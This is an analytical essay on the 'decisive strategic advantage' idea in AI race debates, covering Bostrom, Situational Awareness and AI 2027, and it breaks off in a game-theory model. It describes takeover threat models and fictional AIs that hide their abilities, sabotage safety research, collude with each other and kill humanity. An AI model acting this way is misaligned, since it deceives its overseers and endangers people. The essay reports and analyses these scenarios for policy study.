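# Decisive strategic advantage in AI scenarios and its appeal to national security audiences

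## What is a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the phrase its usual meaning in debates about artificial intelligence. He asked whether one project to build machine intelligence might pull so far ahead that it had "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

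This is a very high standard. A country that could win any war but would suffer terrible losses would not meet it, and neither would a country that could destroy its enemies but not survive their retaliation. The standard also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive strategic advantage then.

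People who fear advanced AI use the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to explain how a machine could take control of the world from humans, while people who fear China use it to argue that the United States has to build the machine first. So an official can read a story meant as a warning against building such a machine and come away wanting to build it before China does.

### The basic terms

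Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at human level or better. For example, a single AGI system could keep a company's accounts, debug its software and draft its contracts as well as the people who do those jobs now. Sources set different thresholds for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher threshold, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks.

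Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that no human can beat does not count, because it can only play chess. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. If a system designs a successor that is better at AI research, the successor may need less time to design the next one, and so on. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in coding agents' engineering work.

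Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Training had rewarded going to that spot as much as getting the coin, so nobody could tell which goal the agent had learned until the coin was moved.

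Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, a system might copy itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and while some consider it implausible, others think it could end in human extinction. They also use the term differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "deviation" from "bounded" loss of control and from "strict" loss of control, which is the kind described in stories of AI takeover.

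### From a research lead to dominance

Bostrom's argument starts from a schematic equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals the optimization power *O* applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled effort) divided by its recalcitrance *R* (how hard it is to improve):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Human engineers supply most of the effort at first, until the point Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system itself begins to supply most of it. Suppose that from then on the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that *O* = *I*, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially as *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level. If improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort has been doubling a system's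 capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. These are toy models, and Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves around the human level.

Bostrom compares the length of this takeoff with the gap between competitors. He looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by between one and 60 months. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be shorter than nearly all gaps in that range, so the leader would finish before anyone else had started. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects could advance together.

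In the middle case, a modest lead can grow. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader has strong superintelligence in month 12, but the rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still needs human engineers to improve it.

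Whether AI could give one actor a decisive advantage depends mostly on how fast it advances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce such an advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Other doubts include whether a lead would survive theft of the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it might not.

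Finally, the leader has to use its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the obvious move, which is to stop every other AI program by threat or by force, making the advantage permanent. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A state that could do this might still choose not to. During the American nuclear monopoly, Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused, and the monopoly ended three years later. Bostrom worries that if superintelligence let a state disarm everyone else without killing anybody, that state would find a first strike much more tempting than Truman did.

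### Who holds it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the term applies roughly when "one faction or entity" can take over the world. That could be a state, a small group inside a state or company, or an AI system, and the consequences are very different in each case.

National security writers mostly picture a state holding the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly" that would also overturn the nuclear balance. It compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses a narrower term, decisive military advantage, which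 would require superintelligence to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

A small group would find it harder than a country to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the people who build a weapon seldom decide how it is used. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its scientists answered to the US military, which answered to an elected government. Grace argued in the 2014 discussion that the United States might plausibly have dominated the world with the bomb, but that a small group inside it would have struggled to do so. Bostrom explains part of the difficulty. If sixty conspirators out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so everyone involved has reason to keep the existing rules.

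Obedient machines would weaken that protection. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator whose robotic soldiers and police never mutiny. The danger could also arise in a democracy. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, lists concentration of power among the risks of an AI race, because the US government and its allied developers could become a small ruling class and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

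The AI system itself might also hold the advantage. Bostrom argues that a project controlling a superintelligence has great power, but that the system holds that power first and might use it against the project. A state will rarely stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain, and it has to worry about plots among its own people. An AI acting as a single agent might have neither of these constraints on human conquerors. Rendall and colleagues describe this in terms of international relations, where "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it leads, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

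### One premise, two conclusions

Anyone describing an AI takeover has to explain how software could defeat armies. Bostrom's version has four phases. First, researchers build a system that can improve itself. Second, the system improves until it is strongly superintelligent. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Finally, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps with a weapon it has invented. The scenario is believable only if the system is good enough at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons research to beat everyone who might resist.

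None of those skills depends on who the target is. If an AI system could overpower humanity, someone who controlled it could presumably use it to overpower a rival country, which is an easier task. A reader in a defense ministry can substitute a rival country for humanity without disputing the scenario, and needs only the extra assumption that the system will obey.

The substitution is imperfect, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever having a decisive strategic advantage. Destroying civilization, and itself along with it, would be easier than dominating it. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI might be capable of taking over or badly destabilizing the world and still be useless for tilting it reliably towards one country's values in a way that country would find morally acceptable.

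Mateusz also breaks the case for racing into four claims that usually travel together:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to be the country that gets it.
3. The United States can achieve this in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying is still the best option after rivals have reacted to the attempt.

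A takeover scenario makes a vivid case for something close to the first claim and often suggests that the technology is near. It may offer no support for the other claims, which readers supply from their own beliefs. A reader who already believes that American primacy is good and that China will race regardless accepts most of the argument before reading the scenario.

The conclusion "do not build this" also rests on an assumption, that nobody could control the result. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so using it to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. It also acknowledges that some key decision makers take the strategy seriously. Supporters and opponents of the strategy can agree completely about how powerful superintelligence would be and still disagree about whether people could steer it.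 Making the AI in a scenario more powerful raises the stakes for both sides without settling that disagreement. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, likens superintelligence to having nuclear weapons a year before Russia does, with a strong incentive for whoever gets there first to use the advantage.

### When a warning adds to the danger

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), published three years before *Superintelligence*, catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm. One that closely fits this case is the attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and limited time to search through them, so public debate about a target's worst vulnerability shortens the search. Bostrom's example is a country that constantly discusses defending against viral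 attack, which signals that viruses are a promising weapon.

Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid account triggers psychological processes that dry prose would not. This hazard is relevant to the choice to write a scenario with dates, characters and a White House meeting instead of a technical paper. Staying silent is not an easy remedy, because clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it. Bostrom acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that they help on balance.

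Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and people dispute whether the first superintelligence would give its owner control of the world. If it would not, a government that races because of a scenario is acting on a mistake. That is a more ordinary kind of harm than an information hazard, but it could still start an arms race.

### What would show that scenarios move governments?

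An attention hazard is a possibility, and showing that it has happened requires evidence about particular people and decisions, starting with who read the text. Downloads and praise from other AI researchers are weak evidence of that. It is much stronger evidence if an official names the work in an interview or a government document cites it.

It also matters whether those readers decided to race, to seek limits, or to do nothing. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it, in which case a scenario would do little to move them toward racing or toward limits. It also helps to know what readers thought beforehand, because someone who wanted to outpace China in 2019 and quotes a scenario in 2025 may be using it to illustrate an opinion they already held.

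Influence on policy is the hardest to show, because talk of an AI race is older than the scenarios. Mateusz notes that the US House Committee on Armed Services recommended in 2020 that the country focus on winning the race, and that for years "the race" could as easily mean ordinary economic competition as world domination. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fits either meaning. More chip factories or a bigger defense budget for AI would therefore be weak evidence that the scenarios had influenced policy. Stronger evidence would be a program aimed specifically at AGI or superintelligence, justified by the claim that whoever gets there first takes everything, and adopted by people who can be shown to have got that claim from a scenario. If a government read the same scenario and slowed its own developers down, that would be equally good evidence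 of influence, but in the direction most of the scenarios' authors wanted.

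## What do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 say about who wins?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), are widely discussed forecasts of advanced AI that describe nearly the same few years. In both, AI systems take over AI research around 2027, superintelligence follows within about a year, and China is close behind the United States when it does. *Situational Awareness* concludes that the United States must win. *AI 2027* describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States stays ahead and everybody dies. In the second, ten to twenty American executives and officials end up controlling the strongest AI in the world.

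### Why Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He released *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024), who reviewed the "book-sized manuscript" for the national security outlet Lawfare. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, *Situational Awareness* begins by arguing that trends in computing power, spending and algorithms imply AI that can do any remote job by about 2027. That AI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would arrive roughly a year later.

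Aschenbrenner then imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, working on military technology day and night. In his scenario, they fit the military progress of the twentieth century into less than ten years. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Automated factories would also increase the quantity of weapons, since an economy growing by tens of percent a year could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

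Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, had dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

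A lead of two or three years would open a gap like the one in the Gulf War only if progress is as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. If a century of military progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth about ten years of technology. If it takes twenty, the same gap needs a lead of four to six years. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to build weapons and train people to use them. The coalition had spent years doing both, while a country with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner grants that frictions could slow things down, but thinks older militaries would still be hopelessly outclassed within a few years.

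China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down the other side's military. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, and he says little about what a nuclear power would do while it watched a rival develop it. He concedes in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable one another's superintelligence clusters before anyone gained a permanent lead.

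### How China could catch up

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He still expected strong competition from China once its leaders took AGI seriously, and he thought China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing whatever else it needed.

Situational Awareness estimates that Huawei's best AI chip gave a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. It argues that China could absorb the extra cost, because chips are only part of the cost of a data center. It expects electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and the largest training cluster it foresees would need 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

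Aschenbrenner thinks the United States is ahead in algorithms, by a margin that could soon be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he considers security at American labs so poor that China could take the key ideas whenever it liked. He rejects the objection that stolen ideas are useless without the know-how of the people who had them, arguing that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs and that someone could explain the rest in an hour-long call. He thinks it would be even worse if China stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it would then have its own automated AI researcher. China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and perhaps run it faster by taking less care.

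*Situational Awareness* assumes that China is a frightening competitor but can still be beaten. It argues that lab security will largely decide how strong a competitor China is, so its most urgent recommendation is to lock down the labs. It also calls for the big clusters to be built in the United States and for the labs to work with the military.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an unusual reason for caring who wins. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could enforce one set of beliefs permanently.

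### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would help with safety. He thinks the people running an intelligence explosion might have to pause for six months partway through to make sure they could still trust their systems, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he expects it would not pause at all. He thinks the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether the world gets through the intelligence explosion safely.

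Situational Awareness calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". It argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Under the arms control of the 1980s, each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a country that secretly broke the agreement for a few months might gain a decisive advantage.

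So Aschenbrenner puts the deal at the end, once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States then offers China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promises not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence of their own. He compares this to the US offer of help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for nonproliferation. The promise is the weak point, because China would have to accept it from a country that, on his own account, would soon be able to disarm it at will. China would also have to refrain from attacking American data centers in the months before the offer, when an attack might look like its last chance to stop the United States.

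### The government project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government, not private companies, to be in charge. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that it will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the change of mood he expects to the early weeks of Covid in 2020, when officials went from being unconcerned to shutting the country down, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also expects the government to start late, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got about $6,000 for his experiments, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

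The project might not involve formal nationalization. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs could merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He wants the government in charge because no startup can keep out Chinese intelligence, competing companies would struggle to agree on a pause, and a chief executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

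Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "descriptive", meaning that the government project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. Yet the same chapter argues that the project is the only sane option, even though he is not confident that the government would be competent. For an official, these claims together amount to advice.

### What Aschenbrenner says about alignment

*Situational Awareness* covers loss of control in its own chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*. Aschenbrenner writes there that he is "not a doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new means of mass killing, such as engineered diseases and cheaper, more powerful bombs.

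His account of the technical problem is much less reassuring. Developers steer current models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behavior and training reinforces what they rate well. This works only while people can tell good behavior from bad. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a back door. In another of his examples, a system trained by trial and error to make money running a business might well learn to lie and commit fraud, because both can be profitable, and its developers would have no reliable way to train that out.

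Aschenbrenner thinks the alignment problem is solvable. Researchers would first align systems that are only somewhat smarter than people, for instance by having one AI point out suspicious lines in another's code. They would then use those systems to work out how to align the next ones. In an intelligence explosion, they would have to do this in perhaps less than a year, while the systems changed into something nobody understood. He says this "sounds terrifying" and sees no particular reason to expect superintelligences to keep obeying people unless researchers solve alignment.

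Aschenbrenner's views on alignment and rivalry are in tension. He expects countries to put AI systems in charge of their militaries within a few years, because a country that refused would be dominated by one that did not. Rivalry would therefore put these systems in command of weapons before anyone knew whether they could be trusted. Aschenbrenner sees this, and his remedy is again a longer lead. His chapter on China includes a warning that alignment will be hard, but the main danger there is losing to Beijing or destroying the world in a war with it. Someone who read only that chapter would not conclude that the winner of the race might lose control of its own AI.

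### The race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* tells a story mostly month by month. Its five authors include Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. When they published it in April 2025, they considered the year in the title the most likely one, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

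In AI 2027, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, both fictional. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and by early 2026 its models speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. In mid-2026 China begins merging its AI companies into one national effort. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is roughly six months behind.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain then builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By August the White House thinks about superintelligence much as it thought about nuclear weapons in the Cold War, and it asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. Diplomats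 sketch an arms control treaty, but officials prefer to extend America's lead, and China's attempts to discuss a treaty fail.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned. In training, its developers rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it came to care about succeeding and to treat their rules as an annoyance. It plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4.

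OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging it. Tools that read the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the findings to the *New York Times*, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits based on what they choose.

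### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

In AI 2027, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027, and the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. He fears that the United States could soon topple his government, and his experts have persuaded him that the AIs might be misaligned. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

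Agent-5 begins advising much of the US government. During 2028 it tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each country builds a robot economy and arms it. In 2029 they sign a peace treaty and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The treaty is a sham because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

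In the race ending of AI 2027, China never overtakes the United States. America is ahead when the committee votes and further ahead when it turns down the pause, and in 2028 Agent-5 is stronger than its Chinese counterpart. But America never gets to use its advantage, because by the time its weapons are good enough to threaten China, the AI system that designed them is pursuing its own goals.

### The slowdown ending

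In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then questions isolated copies about their research. The copies tell contradictory lies, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its developers would notice if it plotted against them. It makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead.

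The President makes up for this with computing power. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, he effectively closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but do nothing.

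By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned model. A month later its successor, Safer-3, sets out three options for the President: hold back and let China win, race hard enough to crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues trace the slogan to the investor Marc Andreessen. Safer-4, a full superintelligence, is ready in April. The researchers can no longer follow what their systems are doing, and some beg for more time but do not get it.

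China's AI, DeepCent-2, has been misaligned all along. In July it secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public peace treaty as cover, and Safer-4 reports the whole arrangement to the White House. In 2030 Chinese protesters, helped by drones and by the government's own AI systems, bring down the Communist Party in a bloodless coup. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations and is under "obvious U.S. control".

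Americans do not clearly control it either. In a section called "So who rules the future?", *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee that commands the AI ever gives up its power. Some members might involve Congress, and control could then spread to the public. Others might purge their colleagues and rule indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible and think the struggle would probably be settled in 2028, out of public view.

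### Who holds the advantage, and how big a lead do they need?

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise. One of the takeaways they list for *AI 2027* is that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. They expect other countries to push for a deal, and possibly go to war, to avoid what would amount to surrender.

AI 2027 differs from Situational Awareness on who would actually hold a decisive strategic advantage. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants it to belong to an American-led alliance of democracies, and he trusts courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the US government. But he also imagines a dictator whose robotic soldiers would never mutiny, and such soldiers would not mutiny against an American president either. AI 2027 applies this worry to the US, describing how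 a president or chief executive could replace subordinates with loyal AIs, or have AIs trained to be secretly loyal, and how each generation of AI could pass that loyalty to the next.

*AI 2027* is also less clear than *Situational Awareness* about what a lead in time can buy. The gap between the two countries' AI projects is small throughout:

| Date in the story | Gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent |
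|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent is about six months behind |
| August 2027 | Two months behind; AI speeds up research 25 times in the US and 10 times in China |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Roughly equal |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | AI speeds up research 200 times in the US and 150 times in China |

On the fastest timetable in Situational Awareness, a lead of a few months might be enough to win a war outright. In the race ending of AI 2027, the United States has a three-month lead, but two years later it is in a standoff with China, and both countries are heavily armed with new weapons. In the slowdown ending, the United States wins without defeating China's army, because its own AI is loyal and China's AI, DeepCent-2, is willing to betray Beijing in a deal. More computing power gives the American side a better bargaining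 position, but the story gives no reason to think China would have fallen without a fight if DeepCent-2 had been loyal.

Both works also treat the American side as more or less a single competitor once the race intensifies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, instead gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind.

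The two works differ widely on loss of control, though neither gives a probability in its main argument. Aschenbrenner expects people to muddle through if they are competent and have enough time. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Even the race ending may be optimistic in one respect, since they think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

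### What Kokotajlo and colleagues want readers to do

Aschenbrenner tells his readers what to do, but Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly avoid doing so. They write near the top of their website that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They invite readers to argue with the scenario and offer prizes for the best alternatives.

At the point where its story splits, *AI 2027* says that slowing down is a better choice than racing, though it does not endorse many of the decisions in either ending. It describes the slowdown ending as a best guess at how humanity might get by with luck, hard work on alignment, and good people winning power struggles. It also says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and is not a plan anyone should aim for. Rodriguez and Cox, who count Vice President Vance among the scenario's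 readers, report that the team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Some readers could miss these notes, because the PDF edition has no such statement on its opening page and puts the longer explanations in appendices. The original scenario also has no third ending that shows what its authors would prefer, so a reader who wants to know what to do has to choose between extinction and an American victory.

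### Is the slowdown ending a prize worth winning?

A reader who wants the United States to win can find a lot to like in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Poverty disappears, many diseases have cures, China holds elections, and geopolitical conflicts mostly die down or end in America's favor. The President picks the most aggressive of his three options, and it works. The policies that lead to this outcome are ones a China hawk might already support, including tighter export controls on chips, government direction of the AI companies, and cyberattacks that slow China's progress by 40%.

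In *AI 2027*, the decision to slow down saves humanity and delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain can accept this delay because it takes over its rivals' computing power. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to gain time for safety work, and a reader of *Situational Awareness* could reasonably take the slowdown ending as an illustration of it.

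But most of what goes right is luck. China considers war and does not start one. Within a few months the researchers find an alignment method that works, and by April they are relying on safety tests that the AIs mostly wrote themselves. DeepCent-2 happens to have goals that Safer-4 can satisfy without giving up much. The ten to twenty people in charge turn out to be fairly decent, at least in the website's summary, where Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce this with "thankfully". So the story supports the view that an aligned superintelligence would be enormously valuable to whoever held it. It gives much weaker support to the view that a country should gamble on getting one, because it shows one successful gamble without indicating how often such gambles would succeed.

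### Does the race ending show that racing is fatal?

Competition does cause much of what happens in the race ending. The main argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is close behind, and Agent-5 later uses the race with China to win more autonomy. Kokotajlo and colleagues list as one of their takeaways that an international race will lead developers to cut corners on safety.

Still, the United States races to build Agent-4 in both endings of AI 2027, and in the slowdown ending it resumes racing in February 2028 and survives. The endings differ in how the committee responds to evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. The race ending is therefore about the danger of racing with a misaligned AI after its developers have been warned about it. A reader who thinks alignment will be easy can accept the rest of the story, assume Agent-4 is aligned, and conclude that the United States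 wins.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give reasons for the goals they assign to Agent-4. They explain how training that rewards success could produce a system that only appears honest, and they cite experiments in which existing models deceived their trainers or cheated on tests. But they also write that they are very uncertain about what goals early AGIs would have and that researchers have reached no consensus, so a skeptic could still doubt that a system like Agent-4 would have those goals.

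AI 2027 makes a better case against refusing to negotiate. In November 2027 China offers a pause while people still have some control over events, and the United States turns it down. The two countries make peace in 2029, under an agreement the AIs have designed to suit themselves. Aschenbrenner could reply that a two-year lead would have let OpenBrain shut down Agent-4 without worrying about DeepCent. The scenario does not test that, because OpenBrain is never more than about six months ahead before the committee votes.

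## Does a winner-takes-all prize make racing rational?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American decision-makers keep a suspect AI running because a Chinese company is two months behind. Whether that is sensible depends partly on what the Chinese company would do if the Americans stopped. Game theory studies choices like this, where each side's best move depends on the other's. People who favor racing usually treat the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma.

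Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organization. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. *Against racing to AGI* assigns payoffs to the racers' version. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing therefore gets a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

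Only the order of these numbers matters, and the argument fails if a country prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Racers usually assume the opposite, because the first country to build AGI would take everything. But racing also makes a disaster more likely, so the size of the prize doesn't by itself determine whether racing is rational.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) weighs the prize against the danger in a model with two identical countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a cautious pace of development and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country then builds AGI and, as the first mover, gets a payoff of *A*. The other gets *B*, which covers whatever it gains by adopting AGI later.

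If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country still wins with probability *x*, which is more than 0 but less than 0.5. If either country races, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

A country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
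|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose the rival is cautious. Racing is then the better choice if

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

which rearranges to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival, before counting the danger. Racing raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second.

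If the rival races, the country loses *c* whether or not it races too, so *c* does not affect the comparison. Racing is better if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > 0, which is always true because *x* is less than 0.5 and *A* is greater than *B*.

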